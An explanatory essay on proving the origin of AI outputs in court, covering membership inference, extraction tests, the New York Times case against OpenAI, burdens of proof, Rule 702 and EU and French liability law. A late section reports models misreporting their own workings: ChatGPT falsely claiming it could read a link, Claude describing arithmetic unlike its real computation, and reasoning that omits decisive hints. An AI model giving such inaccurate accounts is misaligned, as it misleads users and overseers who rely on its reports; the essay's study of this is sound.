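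To measure the false-positive rate, a researcher needs texts that the company could just as easily have included in the training data but didn't. Outsiders rarely have them. Newer articles mention different people and events, and articles that the company filtered out may be shorter or worse written. A method that appears to detect training may therefore be detecting age or quality. Yu and colleagues' results for Wikipedia passages may have the same problem.

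Near-copies, such as slightly different versions of one agency report in five newspapers, make tracing even harder. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership inference attacks often flag texts that merely resemble a training text, and described how a company accused in court could use those errors to discredit the investigator.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) concludes that most evidence offered to show that a model was trained on a particular text is unsound. The exceptions are extracting the text itself from the model and detecting watermarks or random "canaries", which the publisher must have added in advance.

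To make a canary, the magazine could choose one of 1,000 meaningless reference numbers at random and print it in an article. If a model wasn't trained on the article or a copy of it, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would give that number a higher probability than any of the other 999. This false-positive rate is known because the magazine chose the number at random. The method doesn't work for articles already published without a canary.

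### When the prompt contains part of the article

The New York Times attached to its 2023 complaint 100 examples of OpenAI's model allegedly reproducing its articles, according to *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024). OpenAI replied that the Times had "paid someone to hack" its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the examples (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit*, 2024). It added that the Times had to feed in "portions of the very articles" it wanted the model to reproduce (Newser, *OpenAI Claims NYT Paid Someone to Hack It*). The Times answered that the first few words or sentences had been enough (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts*, 2024).

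Supplying an excerpt is how an extraction test normally works, so it doesn't discredit the words that follow unless it made them predictable.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave models excerpts of up to 800 tokens, roughly 600 words. Longer excerpts brought out more memorised text from books in the training data. They also tested a novel published after training ended, and no passage had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of appearing word for word, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. The models were the kind that continue text rather than chat, so the figures don't apply directly to ChatGPT, but they make it very unlikely that a model could produce a long exact continuation of a text it wasn't trained on.

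That continuation still might not come from the Times's own copy. Microsoft's Phi 4, which the researchers describe as not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced a Bible passage and part of a Barack Obama speech that one of those books quoted. The model had probably learned them elsewhere. Similarly, if a news article quotes a press release, a model that reproduces the quote may have learned it from another source.

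Tens of thousands of attempts may also be less remarkable than they sound. If the Times made 30,000 attempts, split equally among 100 articles, each article got 300. A passage with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt would then have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

When a prompt contains the answer, a model can produce it without having been trained on it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that a chat version of OLMo 2 repeated passages on request equally often whether or not they came from its training data. They also searched for and found prompts that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous ice hockey quotation, but the same procedure made it produce a basketball player's remark from 2026, long after its training had ended.

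A summary in the prompt can also give away the answer, though less obviously. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticises a paper that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books from modified commercial models. The researchers' prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages, and they counted matches as short as five words. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a walk to the marsh, a good model might write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorised anything.

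In 24 of the paper's 243 results, the researchers reported recovering 20% to 51% of a book, although no answer matched more than 20 words in a row from the passage it was meant to reproduce. They hadn't run the same procedure on books the models had never seen, so nobody can tell how much of the total was due to chance. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. He published his criticism because current and prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite the paper in copyright cases.

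The Times case now also has evidence from ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that its expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the sample of 20 million chats, and that the publishers' experts found similarly low rates. If the sample is representative, that is about 12,000 for every 10 billion chats. The longest passages the brief mentions are 29 and 43 words long, and the 29-word passage is shorter than the usual minimum for proving memorisation.

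Most of those users were probably not asking for a Times article, so the rate is weak evidence of what happens when someone does. OpenAI's expert also asked about 710 of the publishers' works and found no reproductions in more than 68,000 answers. The publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts, partly on models the public can't use. By OpenAI's account, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works and, on average, less than 4.4% of each of those works.

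An average of 4.4% could mean 44 words from every 1,000-word article, or about 850 words from each of five articles in a hundred and almost nothing from the rest. Those five would matter a great deal to a publisher suing over them. Similarly, the average for Books3 doesn't show Llama's near-complete copy of *1984*.

A match in the chat logs may come from an article that the user pasted in or ChatGPT found online, rather than from the model's weights. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI accuses the publishers of confusing training with web browsing. The difference could affect the result of the case. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) describes a brief by the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side. The Foundation argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably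 fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

Judge Stein had not ruled on either side's motion by 2 November 2026. The publishers haven't yet asked him for judgment against OpenAI over the outputs, because they want him to decide first whether to punish the company for allegedly destroying evidence. The dispute over the Times's excerpts may therefore continue after he rules on training.

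## Proving the origin in court

The director doesn't have to know for certain where the fraud accusation came from. In an ordinary American or English civil case, a party only has to show that its version is more likely than not to be true. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses. Because the tests often leave the origin uncertain, the result can depend on who has that burden.

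### Who has to prove what

| Question in an American case | Who has to prove it | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Did the output copy the trade magazine's article? | The publisher | More likely than not |
| Did somebody else supply the accusation, so that Section 230 applies? | The provider | More likely than not |
| Did the provider take too little care over a private person? | The private person | More likely than not |
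| Did the provider know that a claim about a public figure was false, or recklessly disregard its truth? | The public figure | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Did a copied passage come from the customer's upload, so that an indemnity doesn't cover it? | Unsettled, perhaps the provider | More likely than not |

Courts don't attach a number to "clear and convincing", but lawyers often use 75% as a rough guide. The standard is hard for a public figure like Starbuck to meet. Even if an expert proved beyond doubt that Google's AI had invented the accusations, Starbuck would still have to show what particular people at Google knew.

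A defamation claim doesn't always require proof of origin. The false sentence on the consultant's screen is enough to show what the assistant generated, and the director can argue that a careful provider would have checked that sentence against the report. Air Canada lost its chatbot case even though nobody ever found out why the chatbot was wrong.

American courts let a copyright owner prove copying indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two texts are too similar for coincidence. If the provider trained its model on the magazine article and three paragraphs of it appear in the summary, a court will usually infer copying. The provider then in practice needs to produce evidence of another source, such as a log showing that the consultant pasted the article in.

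German judges apply a stricter standard in a full trial. They must have no reasonable doubt about the facts, though some doubt may remain possible. GEMA met that standard against OpenAI. The publishers who won the injunction over Google's AI Overview only had to show that the facts were probable, which is enough for a preliminary injunction in Germany.

### Rule 702 and the error rate

Before an expert can tell an American jury that an accusation came from the model's weights, the judge must allow the testimony. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling the expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, and results from reliable methods that the expert applied reliably to the case. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman,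 explains that a 2023 amendment wrote the "more likely than not" standard into Rule 702 because many courts had been leaving reliability for the jury to weigh.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges could assess a scientific method by asking whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. A method doesn't have to pass on every point. Minnesota, where Wolf River is suing Google, is one of the states that give more weight to general acceptance.

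The error rate is the hardest of these for origin tests, because it has to be the rate for the task at issue in the case. A probe that rarely errs when tested on a small open model with names from Wikipedia passages may err much more often on an accusation that a commercial model garbled while summarising a long report. If an expert offers the laboratory error rate without testing the probe on a similar task, the other side will probably ask the judge to exclude it.

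### From a test result to a probability

Even an accurate test can mislead a jury that ignores the other evidence. Suppose the accusation came from either the report or the weights, and an expert's test for identifying the source is wrong 4% of the time in either case. Before the test, the other evidence suggests only a 10% chance that the accusation came from the weights, perhaps because the report discusses the director's legal troubles at length. The test then points to the weights.

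In 1,000 cases like this one, the accusation would come from the weights in 100, and the test would correctly identify 96 of those. It would come from the report in the other 900, and the test would wrongly attribute 36 of those to the weights. So the test would attribute the accusation to the weights 132 times and be right in 96 of them, or about 73%. Lawyers sometimes present the 4% error rate as if it meant a 96% chance that the result is right, which would be true here only if the two sources had been equally likely beforehand.

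The same calculation in odds is

$$\frac{P(W \mid T)}{P(R \mid T)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(T \mid W)}{P(T \mid R)}$$

Here $W$ means that the accusation came from the weights, $R$ that it came from the report, and $T$ that the test points to the weights. The last fraction measures the strength of the test and is 0.96/0.04, or 24, in this case, so odds of 1 to 9 become 24 to 9.

| How often the test is right | Strength | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
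|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 24 | 73% | 96% |
| 72% | 2.6 | 22% | 72% |
| 52% | 1.1 | 11% | 52% |

The percentages in the first column are illustrative, loosely based on the published scores of the best probe, a simple probe tested on misleading passages, and the best attribution method. The probe scores are average F1 scores, not the share of correct answers, so they can't be used directly in the formula in a real case.

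If the starting probability is 10%, the best test raises it enough to win an ordinary case, but not quite to 75%. In an evenly balanced case, the weakest test raises the probability from 50% to 52%, which is formally more likely than not. A sensible judge would not want a $10 million verdict to depend on such a small change, and Rule 702 is meant to prevent this by excluding unreliable methods.

The two sides will also argue about the starting figure. The director's expert might say 50% and the provider's 10%, and the test can't show which is right. Basing the figure on evidence about the particular case helps, such as whether the model produces the accusation when asked about the director without the report. Courts distrust bare statistics. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts court refused to hold a bus company liable for an accident merely because it ran the only licensed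 bus line on the street.

Because the test has only two possible answers, the 73% is valid only if other evidence has already ruled out invention.

### How the methods measure up

| Method | What anyone knows about its errors | Probable value in court |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the answer with the report and linked pages | The jury can check the comparison | Strong |
| Rerun test | The number of runs gives a margin of error | Good if the unaltered request still produces the claim |
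| Context attribution | Tested at predicting the effect of removing text, but close to guessing at identifying what a model had learned | Useful if the weights don't contain the claim |
| Probe of hidden states | Low in the best laboratory test, much higher with misleading passages | Weak until someone tests it on the model in dispute |
| Extraction test | Comparison texts limit the false positives | Good for copied text, poor for a reworded accusation |
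| Text matching | Long matches are rarely accidental | Strong evidence of training, weaker evidence of cause |
| Influence functions | Estimates often correspond weakly to real effects | A way to choose which articles to read |
| Membership inference | Usually unknown, except with canaries | Weak without a canary |

The comparison and the rerun test are well suited to court because a jury can understand them and the opposing side can repeat them. They also cost the least.

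Among the methods for tracing output to training data, an extraction test with comparison articles is the easiest to defend as having a known error rate. The test limits false positives to one in a hundred only if the comparison articles are chosen fairly, and the opposing expert will focus on that choice.

### The stalled Rule 707

Rule 702 covers expert testimony, but a party might offer evidence without an expert. Suppose the consultancy's office manager runs a commercial attribution tool without knowing how it works, prints a score that points to the provider's model as the source, and brings the printout to court. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to the printout.

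Furman's committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The original draft, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have applied Rule 702's reliability tests to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, but they disagreed about whether the courts needed a rule. One witness in the U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) had searched for cases in which a party offered a generative AI's conclusions without an expert and found none. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

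On 7 May 2026 the advisory committee decided not to advance the rule and wrote a new draft. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert after all. The committee above it also declined to act in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The advisory committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

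The notes to the new draft are still a useful guide to what a sceptical judge might ask. They suggest considering whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find it unreliable, unless validation studies show a low error rate.

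If a provider tested its own closed model with its own probe and said that the accusation came from the consultant's report, the director's expert couldn't repeat the test without the provider's cooperation. A judge could reasonably make that cooperation a condition of admitting the result.

The director can still show the jury the summary itself, because the director is offering it as the false statement in dispute, not as a reliable opinion.

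### What has persuaded judges so far

Judges have decided the leading cases on simple evidence. In the Walters case, chat logs and the journalist's testimony showed what he had given ChatGPT and what it had generated. GEMA won against OpenAI using the company's admission about its training data and ChatGPT's answers to short questions, so nobody had to examine the model's weights.

The Munich judges in the AI Overview case compared the overview with the pages it cited and found accusations that none of those pages contained. The comparison doesn't show whether they came from the model's weights or were made up, but the judges didn't need to know which. In the Cohere case, the publishers' examples of output with retrieval on and off helped their claims survive a motion to dismiss, but no jury has considered those examples yet.

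None of these decisions relied on a probe, an attribution score or an influence function. This is partly because the parties often agreed on the facts that such a test would address, and partly because a judge could usually decide the case by ruling out one source without identifying the true one. Disputes over indemnities may be the first to need more detailed evidence, since a clause that divides the loss by origin requires somebody to quantify each source's contribution.

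Admissions are especially valuable because they make a test unnecessary. The director's lawyer can ask the provider to admit that a particular model was in use, that web search was off, or that the model's training data included a newspaper's website. In American courts, a party can send these requests before trial, and a party that ignores them usually counts as having admitted the facts they state.

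### Asking the model where it got a claim

An assistant's answer to "Where did you get that?" is poor evidence, even though asking is the easiest test and the answer is usually confident. When Riehl asked ChatGPT whether it could read the link to the lawsuit, it answered yes, although it had no internet access.

Experiments have compared models' explanations of their answers with the computations that produced them. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Inside the model, however, one path had estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. Claude had apparently learned its explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic.

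*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to the director's problem. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In most cases, then, the reasoning left out something in the context that had determined the answer. Newer models have since replaced both models. The experiment examined reasoning written before the answer, and an explanation written afterward may be better or worse.

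A model's account of its own output can depend partly on its internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted an out-of-place word into Claude's answer and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added a representation of that word to the model's earlier hidden states, Claude more often said it had meant to write the word, and sometimes made up a reason. A researcher could therefore make the model claim a word it hadn't chosen.

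If an investigator asks the model in a new chat where an accusation came from, the model has no record of the original calculation and can only guess from what the investigator pastes in. It also has no list of its training texts, so an answer such as "I learned this from a 2016 article in the local newspaper" may be made up, like the accusation itself.

In an abstract that Solum (2026) reproduces in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule of American evidence law squarely prevents an ordinary witness from repeating what a chatbot concluded. Bellin proposes extending the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating another person's statement as proof that it is true. Furman's committee considers that rule a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI. Bellin replies that the hearsay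 rule already has a well-developed framework for deciding which statements courts should admit.

Bellin's proposal might not help Google against Starbuck. The hearsay rule doesn't exclude an opposing party's own statements, so Starbuck could argue that the chatbot's "admissions" were Google's. A court would then have to decide whether a chatbot's statements count as the company's, as the tribunal did in the Air Canada case.

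A lawyer can still use the model's answer as a lead. If the assistant replies that the conviction is on page 14 of the report, anyone can check that page. If the accusation is there, the lawyer can use the page as evidence instead of the assistant's reply.

### Evidence and presumptions under EU product law

European Union law deals with some of these difficulties by making the company produce evidence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*. Under a correction made in May 2026, it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

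The new rules treat software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers, but they would do little for most people in the director's position. They compensate individuals only for death, personal injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work at all. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) exclude liability for pure economic loss, invasions of privacy or discrimination on their own. The supplier can't claim because it is a company, and the rules don't cover its lost contract anyway. They don't cover copyright infringement either. If the accusation caused the director to develop a medically recognised depression, the director might have a claim and could then recover earnings lost through the illness.

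Even that claim would face an objection, because under the recitals information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the older law, a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's highest court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A provider will argue that a false sentence is information too, and the injured person will answer that the defect is in the software that generated it. No court has yet settled this under the new rules.

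Suppose a patient uploads a hospital leaflet that gives a dose of 5 milligrams, the assistant's summary gives 50, and the patient is hospitalised. If the patient's evidence makes the claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs of the uploaded leaflet, the retrieved pages and the hidden instructions. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the provider to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help with logs like Perplexity's. The provider can also ask for the patient's copy of the leaflet.

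The patient normally has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. But the court presumes a defect if the provider fails to disclose evidence as ordered. If a defect is established and the harm is the kind it typically causes, the court also presumes the causal link. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions.

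The origin would still matter to whether the assistant was defective. If the leaflet gave 50 milligrams, the provider could argue that the patient had a right to expect only a faithful summary. If the model added the zero, the provider couldn't make that argument. Where a defective assistant and a careless leaflet writer both contributed to the injury, the provider can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the writer, though it may be able to recover some of the money later.

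### Presuming that a company used a work

Copyright owners often can't see what a company trained its model on, so they want courts to presume that their work was used. On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament voted by 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, for a resolution that supports such a presumption (Agence Europe's *MEPs want to protect and remunerate copyrighted works used by generative AI* (2026)). The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) calls for AI companies to list every protected work they use. If a company didn't fully comply, a court would presume that it had used the work in dispute unless the company proved otherwise.

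The presumption would cover retrieval as well as training. A company that lost would also pay the owner's reasonable legal costs, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. But the resolution only asks the European Commission to propose a law, and there is no sign yet that the Commission has done so.

France has come closer to passing one. Its Senate unanimously adopted a bill by Senator Laure Darcos in April 2026 (Satellifacts' *PPL IA et droit d'auteur* (2026)). According to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d’auteur* (2026), the bill would have courts presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if some sign in the system's development, deployment or output made that use plausible. A committee of the National Assembly adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November (Burnod's *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (2026)). The full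 Assembly ran out of time the next day before reaching the bill (Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026)).

Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, opposes the bill and would prefer a tax. The Journal du Net opinion piece *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) objects that providers would have to prove they did not use a work, which it considers impossible, and predicts more lawsuits. This objection overstates the difficulty for a provider that kept its training data, since the provider can search that data for the work. It is more convincing for a small company that built its product on somebody else's model and has never seen the training data.

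The three paragraphs in the consultant's summary would probably be enough to trigger the French presumption. If the provider had a log showing that the consultant had uploaded the article, the provider could explain the match and argue that the output no longer made it plausible that the model was trained on the article. Without that log, the provider would have to search its training data, and finding no copy of the magazine's page might not be enough if another website had reprinted the text.
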